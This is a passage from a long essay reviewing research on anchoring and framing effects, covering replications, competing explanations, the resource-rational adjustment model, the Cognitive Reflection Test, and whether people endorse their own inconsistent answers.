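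Problems with Ariely's other work are another reason to want independent evidence. In September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, after Simonsohn and his colleagues found signs of tampering in the data. Their *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* concluded that somebody had altered 13 students' grades to produce one of the paper's findings. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, asked for the retraction. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he wasn't sure how it had happened. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) lists one earlier retraction for Ariely and two of his papers with expressions of concern, but the anchoring paper is not among them.

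Simonsohn and his colleagues had examined the anchoring paper in 2013 and found its statistical results too strong to be explained by selective reporting. Their test isn't designed to detect invented data, so replications by other people, using their own data, are more reassuring. Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year. In 2013 he asked what they would pay to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, and students with higher digits again offered more. SangSuk Yoon, Nathan Fong and Angelika Dimoka also reproduced the effect with real purchases, though they didn't tell participants how they had generated the random prices.

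That omission may matter. In an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, 316 people each received a bottle of wine and rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell the wine at that price, then gave the lowest price they would accept. Those with above-median rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79. The anchoring index was about 6%, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment was several times larger than the original one with social security numbers, and participants had no reason to think the number meant anything.

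The Amsterdam researchers then compared 19 studies in which anchors might have affected real purchases or payments. Anchors had no effect where people could clearly see that the numbers were random, and a substantial effect in the other studies. The researchers concluded that people follow an anchor when they mistakenly think it is informative, which is very close to the evidence account.

There are three problems with this conclusion. First, the transparently random numbers came from only two papers. Second, in the other studies, numbers that people might have mistaken for information, such as social security digits, had a larger effect than numbers that really were informative, even though nobody should trust a social security number more than a suggested price. Third, *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) describes an online experiment that varied how much participants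 learned about how the anchor came about. Learning more should have made them less likely to mistake the anchor for a hint, and so weakened its effect, but the effect got stronger.

In larger surveys, the effect on prices falls somewhere in between. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies suggested. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers estimates of facts as well as prices. It found that random anchors have a reduced effect, or none, which supports the evidence account more than any single experiment does.

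That finding comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids the problem by varying the features of anchors within one experiment on 1,968 people, with a plan registered in advance. Anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer, and when people felt they knew about the subject. Both results fit the evidence account. More extreme anchors had a greater effect, which fits it less well. Telling people in which direction from the anchor the answer lay, as Many Labs did, also made little difference, though somebody looking for evidence ought to use such a hint.

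There is less sign that the effect of random numbers disappears for estimates of facts than for prices. According to a comment in the LessWrong forum discussion *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, the statistician Andrew Gelman has used the United Nations question as a classroom demonstration and generally found an effect in the expected direction. His students got their numbers on paper instead of from a wheel, so they could more easily suspect a hint. A large version of the original experiment, with a visibly fair wheel and no instruction to start from its number, would be more informative than most of the studies described here.

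### Three explanations and their tests

If people don't treat a random number as evidence, something else must move their estimates toward it. Tversky and Kahneman's paper proposes that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, and psychologists have proposed several other mechanisms.

According to Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler's theory of selective accessibility, someone who has to say whether African countries' share of UN membership is more or less than 65% briefly considers whether it could be 65%. This brings to mind facts that fit a high figure, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still the easiest to think of when she makes her own estimate. If the number had been 10%, she would have thought about the countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

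In the last of the dice studies, Englich and her colleagues found that incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for lawyers after a high sentencing demand than after a low one, as the theory predicts. Chapman and Johnson's five experiments are also consistent with the theory. Prompting people to think about how an item differed from the anchor reduced the anchor's influence.

Other results are less favourable to the selective accessibility theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) tried repeatedly to reproduce one of its central findings and failed (*Failures to Replicate a Key Result of the Selective Accessibility Theory of Anchoring*). The results of the metastudy with 1,968 people also fitted the theory worse than they fitted insufficient adjustment or explanations based on random noise in people's judgments.

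Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the scale, not their beliefs about the thing they are judging. After thinking about a 100-pound wolf, 1,000 pounds sounds enormous, so a person may give a lower figure for a giraffe without imagining a smaller giraffe. One of Ariely and colleagues' results fits this well. After the experiment with ten-minute noises, participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Their social security numbers had changed the price they asked, but not the noise's place in the ranking.

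Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had people compare 13 random numbers with 13 different objects, all on one scale, before they estimated anything. Each estimate still moved towards the number that had been paired with that object. Scale distortion may contribute to anchoring, but it can't explain this result, because each new number should distort the scale again and wipe out the effect of the one before. Selective accessibility can explain it, since each comparison would have brought to mind facts about a particular object.

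People may also stay close to an anchor because they dislike giving answers that seem extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2019), Joshua Lewis, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported seven studies that varied how extreme a given adjustment looked. In one, people were less likely to move 6 units from the anchor if 6 was the most they could move than if they could move up to 15. The limit gave no information about the right answer, but a move of 6 feels drastic when it is the largest one available. This supports the idea that reluctance to seem extreme plays some part in anchoring, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary anchoring effect comes from it, because most experiments set no such limit.

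### Whether any of them makes the effect rational

Selective accessibility comes closest to justifying the effect. The facts that come to mind are true and relevant, so a person who relies on them is responding to first-order evidence. But which facts she thinks of depends on the wheel. A juror who heard only the prosecution's witnesses because a coin toss had silenced the defence would also be relying on true and relevant evidence, but she would be wrong to convict as readily as if she had heard both sides. The participant is less blameworthy than the juror, because she probably can't tell why some facts occurred to her and others didn't, but the wheel's number still isn't a reason to change her estimate.

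If anchors distort the scale instead, people's beliefs may be sensible and only the numbers they give wrong. This hardly matters for an opinion about giraffes, but it matters a great deal when a judge sets a prison sentence, because the defendant must serve the number of months she chose, however long that seemed to her at the time.

Reluctance to make large adjustments can be a good habit. Someone who starts from a colleague's careful estimate should usually be cautious about moving far from it. But a throw of the dice gives no evidence about the right answer, so a person who knows the starting number came from one has no reason to stay near it.

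Another defence applies to prices, and it doesn't depend on the mechanism behind anchoring. The shopper Ariely and colleagues describe has a range of acceptable prices, so her preferences are incomplete, and she makes no mistake in letting her social security number settle whether she buys the wine for $20. She then sticks to her first choice, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend. Ariely and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion, that what people pay in shops need not reveal what they truly want. The defence and this conclusion can both be right, since a price that was arbitrary to begin with doesn't measure a stable preference, even if nobody made a mistake in paying it.

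The noise experiments suggest that the arbitrary price needn't do much harm. People who had considered 50 cents earned less in total than people who had considered 10 cents ($1.53 against $2.16), but they also listened to fewer noises (2.8 on average against 4.5), so it is difficult to say which group did better. When people instead bid against each other for the chance to be paid for listening, the average payment was 8 cents a noise in groups that had started from 10 cents and 59 cents in groups that had started from a dollar. Competition didn't remove the difference, because all the bidders in a group had seen the same first number.

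The defence is less convincing for the keyboard. It covers only people whose range of acceptable prices ran from about $16 to $56, and the students could have asked themselves what such a keyboard costs in a shop, which is a question of fact. It doesn't apply to the African countries, because people were estimating a true percentage and incomplete preferences were irrelevant. It doesn't apply to the lawyers either, unless the law leaves open whether a shoplifter should get five months or eight. Even then, a defendant could fairly object to a sentence influenced by dice.

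## Anchoring as a way to save time and effort

The students who had five seconds to multiply 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 guessed far too low, but it would be unfair to call them irrational when they had no time to finish. People with plenty of time may sensibly stop early too. If each further bit of thought improves an estimate by less than the one before, at some point the improvement will no longer be worth the time and effort. The estimate of someone who stops then will still be too close to the number she started from.

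The defence from resource rationality treats the anchor as a starting point for thinking, not as evidence. A person may start from the number on a wheel even if it has nothing to do with African countries. The two defences also lead to different predictions. People who treat an anchor as evidence should stay closer to it when it comes from a better source, whereas people who are saving effort should move further from it when they have more time or when a mistake would be more serious.

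### When another step isn't worth taking

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested a mathematical model of this idea that they had developed themselves. A simplified version needs only one equation. Suppose a person corrects her estimate step by step, and each step leaves a fraction *r* of the remaining error. If her starting number is wrong by *E*, then after *n* steps she is still wrong by *E* × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>, and

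total cost = (time cost × *n*) + (error cost × *E* × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>)

Suppose she starts 50 units from the truth, each step removes a fifth of the error (so *r* is 0.8), and she loses 1 point for each unit of error. The first step cuts the error from 50 to 40, which saves her 10 points, and the second cuts it from 40 to 32, which saves 8. The eighth step saves 2.1 points and the ninth only 1.7. If the time and effort of each step are equivalent to losing 2 points, she should stop after the eighth.

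| Steps taken | Error left | Total cost if a step costs 2 | Total cost if a step costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 24.4 | 40.4 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 27.4 | 51.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 40.6 | 80.6 |

When the penalty for each step is 4, she does best to stop after five steps. Her error is then about 16.4, or 33% of the distance between the anchor and the truth, compared with 17% after eight steps. That 33% is about as large as the anchoring index for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an index of that size can arise without anyone being careless.

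Only the ratio between the two costs matters. If errors also became twice as expensive, eight steps would again be best.

The example is flawed because it assumes that she knows how far she is from the truth, and anyone who knew that would practically know the answer. In the full model, she instead decides beforehand to take the number of steps that works best on average for questions of that kind, so anchoring is stronger when the anchor is further off. Eight steps from an anchor that is wrong by 100 leave an error of 16.8, twice as much as eight steps from one that is wrong by 50.

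### Random steps towards a belief

In the full model, the person adjusts towards her own beliefs, so if those are wrong, no amount of adjusting will bring her to the truth. She also moves indirectly, by considering a small random change to her current estimate at each step. If the new number seems more plausible, she adopts it. If it seems less plausible, she may still adopt it, with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the old number.

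For example, a person estimating what percentage of United Nations members are African countries might start at 65%, consider 60%, find it more plausible and move there. She then considers 63%. If that seems two-thirds as plausible as 60%, she has a two-in-three chance of moving to it.

This procedure is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which statisticians use to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. The anchor has a large influence on her answer after a few steps but stops mattering after enough of them, when she gives each answer with a probability equal to her belief that it is true. Her answers therefore vary however long she thinks, and the shrinking error in the simple formula is only an upper limit on the anchor's remaining influence.

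The model's random steps can explain why anchors have more effect on ill-informed people. If someone has little idea of the answer, neighbouring numbers seem almost equally plausible, so she accepts steps in the wrong direction nearly as often as steps in the right one and doesn't get far from the anchor. If she has a firm idea, she rejects most of the wrong steps. The evidence account predicts the same pattern, but nobody in this model treats the anchor as evidence.

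The model's developers don't claim that the brain runs this algorithm. Their argument requires only that further thought brings diminishing returns, as it would with many other ways of improving an estimate.

### Simulating ten known findings

The developers then checked whether the model could reproduce ten findings from earlier anchoring experiments. They asked people online how likely they thought various answers were, and used the replies as the beliefs in the model. For most experiments, they then chose the step size and time cost that best fitted the results.

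Anchors that people think of themselves may work differently from anchors that an experimenter supplies. When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many Americans start from 212°F and go down, because they know that water boils at a lower temperature in thin air. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that people adjust less from such self-generated anchors when they are short of time, drunk or busy remembering something else, and more when they are paid for accuracy or warned about the bias. With supplied anchors, payment and warnings made no clear difference. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from their own numbers, and that supplied numbers influence them in some other way, such as by bringing certain facts to mind.

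Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson offered a simpler explanation in 2010. People who start from 212°F know which way to adjust, but people asked whether an unfamiliar quantity is above or below a supplied number often don't. If they are unsure of the direction, trying harder may move their estimate the wrong way as easily as the right way. When the experimenters told participants whether the answer was higher or lower, payment for accuracy reduced the effect of supplied anchors too.

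The model's explanation is much the same. Its developers found that people's beliefs were much vaguer about the quantities in experiments with supplied anchors. In the simulations, payment raised adjustment from self-generated anchors from 66% of the distance to the correct answer to 78%, but left adjustment from supplied anchors at 44%. This may also be why paying people didn't weaken the effect of the wheel. However, the large metastudy of anchoring found that telling people which way to adjust made little difference, so not knowing the direction probably isn't the whole explanation.

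The table compares some of the simulations with what people did.

| Result | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average anchoring index for 15 quantities, with supplied anchors | 48% | 53% |
| Average adjustment from self-generated anchors | 81% | 81% |
| Adjustment while remembering eight letters, and without that task | 72% and 101% | 83% and 102% |
| Reduction in anchoring when people were paid for accuracy, with supplied anchors | 8% | 42% |

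The first two rows are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because its developers had adjusted it to fit those experiments. The model's moderate success in predicting which of the 15 quantities would show strong anchoring is more impressive. It clearly fails in the last row, where it greatly overestimates how much people respond to payment.

Russo and Schoemaker asked business students for the last three digits of their telephone numbers, added 400, and asked whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after the resulting year. The students' estimates of the date rose steadily with that number, although the correct date is 451. The developers applied the model to this experiment with settings reused from another one, without any new fitting. It reproduced the rise but exaggerated it for the highest numbers.

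### Paying for time and paying for accuracy

A better test is to change the costs and see whether people respond. Lieder and colleagues did this with a game in which participants saw a bus timetable, ten examples of when a bus actually left, and the time at which someone reached the stop, then predicted when he would board. Everyone learned about the buses from the same kind of examples, so differences in knowledge mattered less than in questions about Attila.

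Each prediction could earn 100 points. Participants lost 30 points for every second they took in some rounds, 10 points for every unit of error in others, both in a third kind and neither in a fourth. Every participant played all four kinds of round. The first experiment had no supplied anchor, and the researchers inferred people's starting point from the pattern of their mistakes. In the second, participants first said whether the man would leave before or after a given time, which was sometimes early and sometimes late. After the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task, 24 participants remained in the first experiment and 43 in the second.

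| Average adjustment towards the correct answer | Errors free | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| No supplied anchor, time free | 44% | 58% |
| No supplied anchor, time costs points | 20% | 43% |
| Supplied anchor, time free | 30% | 44% |
| Supplied anchor, time costs points | 25% | 32% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted less when time was penalized and more when errors were, whether or not they had seen an anchor. Both effects were statistically reliable in both experiments. People also took longer and made smaller errors when errors were penalized. These results fit poorly with Epley and Gilovich's view that effort matters only for self-generated anchors. They also fit poorly with the view that people treat the anchor purely as evidence, since a number doesn't become worse evidence because mistakes are penalized.

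The percentages are harder to interpret. The computer drew each bus's delay partly at random, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. Even a perfect reasoner would give predictions that varied less than the real delays, and so would seem by this measure to have adjusted too little. The comparisons between rounds are still valid, because the delays were equally unpredictable in every round.

People also adjusted by 20 to 25% when they lost points for taking time but not for errors. They would have earned the most points in those rounds by clicking anywhere immediately. They may have cared about being right for its own sake, which is quite possible given that a perfect score on a prediction earned only one cent in the first experiment.

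The supplied anchors had little effect. Each was a time three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus, and the buses were 20 minutes apart in the researchers' example. If people had started from these times and moved less than a third of the way to the correct answer, their average predictions after early and late anchors should have differed by about 14 minutes, but they differed by two. The researchers estimated that people's starting points were about 10 and 13 minutes after the first bus was due, so most people can't have started from the time in the question. The experiment shows that people think longer when it is worthwhile, but it gives much weaker evidence that they adjust step by step from a number they are shown.

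Lieder and colleagues also note that, because each cost had only two levels, the results can't show whether people fine-tune the number of steps they take or switch between a quick way of guessing and a careful one.

### Whether the costs could excuse anything

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) applied the same approach to memory, attention and planning. Several commentaries published with the article raised the worry that researchers can make any mistake look sensible if they may decide afterwards how much time and effort thinking takes. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that in the extreme case the claim is empty, since "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". They added that people who look honestly at their own decisions will remember large losses from impatience that they could have foreseen. Dobromir Rahnev wrote that for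 most laboratory tasks it is easy to find assumptions that make behaviour look nearly rational, and that only models with every setting fixed in advance could show that it is.

The anchoring simulations are open to this objection. The fitted number of steps ranged from 5 in one experiment to 1,000 in another. To reproduce the effect of remembering eight letters, the developers had to assume that doing so made the penalty for each step about 1,500 times as large, which surely exaggerates how much harder it makes thinking.

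The simple formula suggests why the fits produce such numbers. Because each step removes the same share of what is left, halving the time cost adds only about three steps when *r* is 0.8. A moderate change in how far people adjust can therefore require an enormous change in cost, so the data are weak evidence of the real costs. The developers also point out that many small steps can have the same effect as a few large ones, so the number of steps isn't meaningful on its own. That is fair, but it also means that the fitted costs don't measure anything.

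Lieder and Griffiths accept much of the criticism. They write that researchers should ideally measure people's limits separately, for instance by testing processing speed or working memory, and that only then can the resulting strategy serve as a standard for how people ought to reason. Where researchers have to fit the costs, they should judge the model by whether it predicts findings it wasn't built to explain. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs suggest a stricter remedy, which is to use the same kind of limit for every task, a limit on how much information the mind can carry. Julia Haas and Colin Klein doubt that anyone could work out the cost of a task by studying it alone, because tasks compete for the same mental resources, as when someone estimates a quantity while remembering eight letters.

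The bus experiments partly avoid the problem, since the researchers set the costs themselves. But they tested only whether people respond to costs in the right direction. A critic of human reasoning could easily accept that they do, since lazy people also try harder when they are paid.

Measuring how close people come to the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time is more informative. Lieder and Griffiths report that in one set of planning tasks people achieved about 86% of that trade-off and made the same move as the ideal strategy about 55% of the time. In simple visual judgements, people took too long, gathering more information than was worthwhile. So people aren't always hasty, and they can do fairly well without being optimal. A similar figure for ordinary anchoring questions would be better evidence of whether people in those experiments stopped at a sensible point.

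### Who decides when to stop

Working out the best time to stop also takes effort. If a person had to calculate the costs and benefits of every further step, the calculation could easily take longer than the steps themselves, and she would then need to decide how long to spend calculating.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that she doesn't have to solve this problem herself, because evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved it by leaving her with good, though perhaps imperfect, habits. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford object that this doesn't explain how anyone learns those habits. A person can recognise the best habit for her surroundings only if she knows what problems she typically meets, and she can never know that for certain from limited experience. They also doubt that models that draw random samples really weigh performance against time and effort in the way the theory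 requires.

The earlier example suggests that a rough habit is good enough. A person who always took six steps would face a total cost of 25.1 when a step costs 2 and 37.1 when it costs 4. The lowest possible totals are 24.4 and 36.4, so this fixed rule comes within 3% of the best in both cases. If nearly any moderate amount of thought is almost as good as the best amount, people don't need to deliberate about when to stop.

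That helps with the objection, but it weakens the theory's predictions. As Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, where many strategies perform almost equally well, people are under little pressure to settle on the best one. People also learn from experience only when they find out how they did. The participants in the bus game saw the correct answer after every prediction, but most people in anchoring experiments answer a few odd questions and never hear whether they were right.

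### Starting from a number somebody mentioned

Even if people stop adjusting at a sensible point, they need a reason to start from the experimenter's number. There is a good reason to start from 212°F when estimating the boiling point of water on Everest, because it is close to the answer and easy to remember, but there is no such reason to start an estimate from a telephone number.

The model's developers give several possible reasons. One is that people expect a question to mention a relevant number. This is the evidence account again, and it has the same difficulty explaining anchors that come from a wheel or a pair of dice. Another is that people's own ideas may be worse than the anchor. Without an anchor, people put Attila's defeat at about AD 950 on average, and most of the anchors were closer to the truth than that. But the anchors were closer by luck, and people couldn't have known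 that they were.

The most promising reason is that the number is already in mind, while finding a better one takes effort. The simple formula shows how much effort would be worthwhile. If a person starts 50 units away and each step adds 2 to her total of error and effort, the lowest total she can reach is 24.4. If she started from a number only 20 units away, four steps would bring her total to 16.2. The better starting point lowers her total by 8.2, about as much as four steps add, so it is worth looking for if she expects to find it in less time than four steps take.

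Someone with no idea of the answer may well fail to find a better starting point. A person who can't tell whether the African share of the United Nations is above or below 65% will struggle to think of a number she trusts more, so she might as well start from 65%. The developers make a similar argument. But this doesn't justify anchoring by people who know the subject. Anybody can think of a better starting point for San Francisco's average temperature than 558 degrees, but that anchor still raised people's estimates. Other researchers have found that people disregard implausible anchors, so the evidence is mixed. The developers consider it an open question whether people choose their anchors rationally.

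The lawyers who threw dice before sentencing a shoplifter are in a similar position. They could have started from the sentences they usually saw for such a crime. If they had been sentencing a real defendant, they would also have had less reason than most people to stop early. Suppose the penalty for errors is 100 times as large as in the first example and the penalty for each step is still 2. The best number of steps then rises from 8 to 28, which leaves an error of only 0.1. A careful judge should therefore take several times as long as someone guessing at trivia, and the dice should barely affect her sentence. The dice affected the lawyers' sentences far more than that. Since no shoplifter was actually going to prison, they may not have thought the question worth more of their time.

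## Do better reasoners, or people who look again, avoid the biases?

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether very high payments for good answers make people less prone to biases. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi four kinds of task, including anchoring questions. The students offered these payments took 40% longer but did hardly any better. This is some evidence against the idea that people adjust from an anchor step by step, because more steps should have brought them closer to the truth, unless they didn't know which direction to adjust.

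Effort alone doesn't seem to remove the biases, but two general arguments for the error account remain. One is that more able and more reflective people show fewer biases. If the best reasoners follow a rule that most people break, that is some reason to trust the rule. The other is that people who find that their own answers conflict want to correct them.

### Ability and reflection, effect by effect

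The psychologists Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*. In these studies, many of the classic biases had no correlation with cognitive ability, though ability did help with some others. The table combines their results with those in a later summary of their work, the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, and adds an example of each bias.

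| Bias | Example | Do abler people show less of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Rating beef as healthier when the label says "lean" | No clear link |
| Anchoring | Giving a higher estimate after seeing a higher number | No clear link |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring how many engineers are in the group when judging whether Dick is one | No clear link |
| Conjunction effect | Thinking a woman likelier to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | No clear link |
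| Outcome bias | Thinking worse of a doctor's decision because the patient happened to die | No clear link |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guessing "red" 70% of the time because a light is red 70% of the time | Yes |

Someone who always guessed red would be right 70% of the time, while someone who matched the proportions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Working that out takes some arithmetic, which may be why ability helps.

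The first five results come from experiments in which each person saw only one version of a problem. The participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the population does, so any link between ability and bias is harder to find. Other evidence points towards a link. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that scores on rationality tests tend to rise with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Peters and Levin, in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, used five variants of the disease problem and found a large framing effect among people who were bad with numbers.

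An earlier study by Stanovich and West found that more able people were less prone to framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, explain why the two results don't conflict. In the earlier study, each person answered both versions of a problem, so a more able person could notice that the versions were equivalent.

LeBoeuf and Shafir measured how much people enjoy thinking hard, using an 18-item questionnaire, the Need for Cognition scale. In their first study, 365 Princeton students saw one version each of up to seven framing problems, and half of them had to give reasons for their choices. All seven problems produced a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble in the "saved" version and 68% in the "die" version. On average, students gave the answer that the wording favoured 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and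 how often they did so was practically uncorrelated with their enjoyment of thinking (0.02). Having to give reasons made a reliable difference in only one problem, the choice between surgery and radiation, where it made the framing effect larger.

In the second study, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. Of the keen thinkers, those who scored high on the questionnaire, 79% chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of the low scorers. Yet the wording influenced both groups' first answers equally. The keen thinkers were more consistent only because they recognised the problem the second time and stuck to the answer that the first wording had led them to. When another team left a week between the versions, keen thinkers were no more consistent than anyone else.

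This partly supports the error account, since people who can see that description invariance applies are more likely to obey it. But they obey it by repeating a choice that depended on which version they read first. McKenzie and colleagues argue that someone with incomplete preferences should do this.

Most of the biases aren't linked to ability. When framing and anchoring are tested between groups, the best reasoners don't give the textbook answer more often than other people do, which removes one reason for thinking that answer is right. This doesn't show that the biases are reasonable. Kahneman and Tversky compared framing effects to perceptual illusions, and nobody expects clever people to be immune to those. It doesn't count against the evidence account either, because a more able student knows no more than a less able one about the usual survival rate for a disease, and so has as much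 reason to take a hint.

### The bat and the ball

The best-known test of whether people stop to think is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the most famous of its three questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The other two questions also bring a wrong answer to mind first. One asks how long a patch of lilies takes to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer that comes to mind is 24 days, and the correct one is 47. The MIT students Frederick tested averaged 2.18 correct answers out of three, and the University of Toledo students averaged 0.57.

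People who score high on the test also do better on many other tests of reasoning. The usual explanation is that low scorers accept the first answer that occurs to them because they are unwilling to make the effort to check it or can't work out the right one. If so, the test directly measures the kind of failing that the error account describes.

Levy's *What does the CRT measure?* (2022) offers a different explanation, which extends his account of defaults and frames. CRT questions resemble trick questions such as "Emily's father has three daughters. He named the first two April and May. What is the third one's name?" People say June instead of Emily because the wording suggests it. Under Grice's principle that speakers cooperate, a listener may assume that a question isn't designed to mislead her, so Levy treats the answer that the wording suggests as an implicit recommendation. He argues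 that a person who finds the question difficult is right to defer to that recommendation.

His argument depends on the questions being difficult for many people, and there is evidence that they are. Patel and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions, left out the tempting wrong answer, and told participants that one of the four options was correct. Participants still got 27% of the questions wrong. People who give the tempting answer also don't seem especially inclined to trust hunches, since they score no higher on a questionnaire about trusting intuition than people who give other wrong answers.

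The best reply to Levy came from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who reviewed the article before publication. He and others have found that similar questions with no tempting wrong answer predict people's style of thinking just as well as the original ones. If that is right, the test can't be measuring a tendency to follow misleading hints, because the people who do badly on it also do badly on questions without such hints.

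Levy answers that people who get these problems wrong may lack the methods needed to solve them. Telling them that they are wrong makes them take longer but doesn't improve their answers, while briefly explaining how the problem works does improve them. Someone who was never taught a method isn't irrational for lacking it. Without the method, she uses any hint in the question or, if there is none, guesses.

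This is a fair defence of the people, but it gives up much of the original claim. Deference now explains which wrong answer they give, and only partly explains why they are wrong. It also applies poorly to the bat-and-ball problem. Anybody who can subtract $1.00 from $1.10 can add $1.10 to 10 cents, so checking the answer takes a few seconds and no special method. A person who skips the check has ignored first-order evidence that took almost no effort to get.

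Levy himself also notes that, in his experience, people who know they are facing a trick question still tend to give the tempting answer. If they were taking the wording as advice, they should have stopped trusting it once they knew about the trick. He suggests that the hint may influence them without their noticing, which is much like Leong's explanation of why students responded to a word that a computer had chosen at random. In both cases the response looks more like a habit than like weighing evidence.

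The evidence in Levy's favour is indirect. American social conservatives score slightly lower on the test than liberals and have more respect for authority, which could mean that they defer more. But the correlation between social conservatism and scores is about 0.11 at most, and it seems much weaker in other countries. Levy acknowledges that nobody has tested his idea directly. He proposes attributing the tempting answer to a trustworthy source for some people and to an untrustworthy one for others, to see whether the source affects their answers. He has shown that a low score needn't mean laziness, but not yet that low scorers are reasoning well.

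### What people say about their own conflicting answers

Kahneman and Tversky let participants decide whether two versions of a problem are the same. In his 2002 Nobel Prize autobiography, Kahneman said that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them".

That is a claim about what people want, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky supported it only with anecdotes. The pair didn't report how many participants they had asked, or how many of those thought they had made a mistake.

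Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, did count. She gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, then showed them each pair together and asked whether people should treat the two versions the same way. Their answers varied enormously between problems:

| Problem | Gave the two versions different answers | Said the versions deserve different answers |
|---|---|---|
| The disease problem | 65% | 10% |
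| How much to pay for a beer from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery | 55% | 60% |
| How often to play tennis with a sore elbow, with or without having paid for a club | 77% | 80% |

The versions of the beer and tennis problems describe different situations, so it isn't very surprising that people defended their answers. The versions of the disease problem describe the same situation, and most students agreed that they had no good reason to answer them differently. Twenty students had answered them differently, and three students defended doing so. Even if all three were among the 20, they made up only 15% of that group.

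A second study by Frisch, published in 1993, gave less clear results. McKenzie and colleagues report that 31% of those who showed the effect on the disease problem in one of its experiments, and 53% in another, did not agree that the two versions should get the same answer. So roughly half to two-thirds thought they had made a mistake, which is a large share but not the near-unanimity that Kahneman's remark implies.

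### Adding arguments on both sides

Some of these people might have defended their answers only because they had never thought about the rule. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky proposed that if a principle is rational, people who understand it better should be more likely to accept it. McKenzie and colleagues tested description invariance this way in three experiments, which they were still preparing for publication in 2025.

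The first concerned a patient who is deciding whether to have a new treatment. Her doctor can say that it cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Participants saw the results in a pie chart, which made it plain that the statements were equivalent. They then judged whether it would be a mistake for the patient to let the doctor's wording influence her, or in her best interest. Before judging, one group read an argument that the wording can't matter because the outcome is the same. Another read that speakers tend to use negative words for results they think poor. A third group read both arguments, and a fourth read neither. Just over half of participants thought that being influenced was in the patient's interest, and the arguments made no significant difference.

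In the second experiment, people rated how lean some ground beef was after a friend had called it "85% lean", and again after a friend had called it "15% fat". The experimenters then showed them the two scenarios side by side, pointed out that only the wording differed, and invited them to change their ratings. Only 15% did, and most of them made the two ratings equal. Since 45% had given different ratings at first, at most a third of that group made their ratings equal. Everyone then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two wordings, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, and did so again after reading arguments for both sides.

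| Average rating of how reasonable it is to rate the beef differently | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| People who had rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| People who had rated it the same | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |

After the arguments, only 2% changed their ratings of the beef. Hearing both sides made people slightly more tolerant of framing effects, and those who hadn't shown a framing effect changed the most.

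These figures are a problem for Kahneman's claim, but participants didn't strongly endorse the effect. Those who showed it were close to neutral on whether it was reasonable, and the average participant thought it somewhat unreasonable. In *Are Framing Effects Reasonable?*, Liu, one of the experimenters, reports that 34% of participants initially called it reasonable to respond differently. Since 45% had done so, at least about a quarter of them didn't defend their own answers. The scenario also made deference unusually sensible, because it told participants that they knew little about food and that the friend knew a lot.

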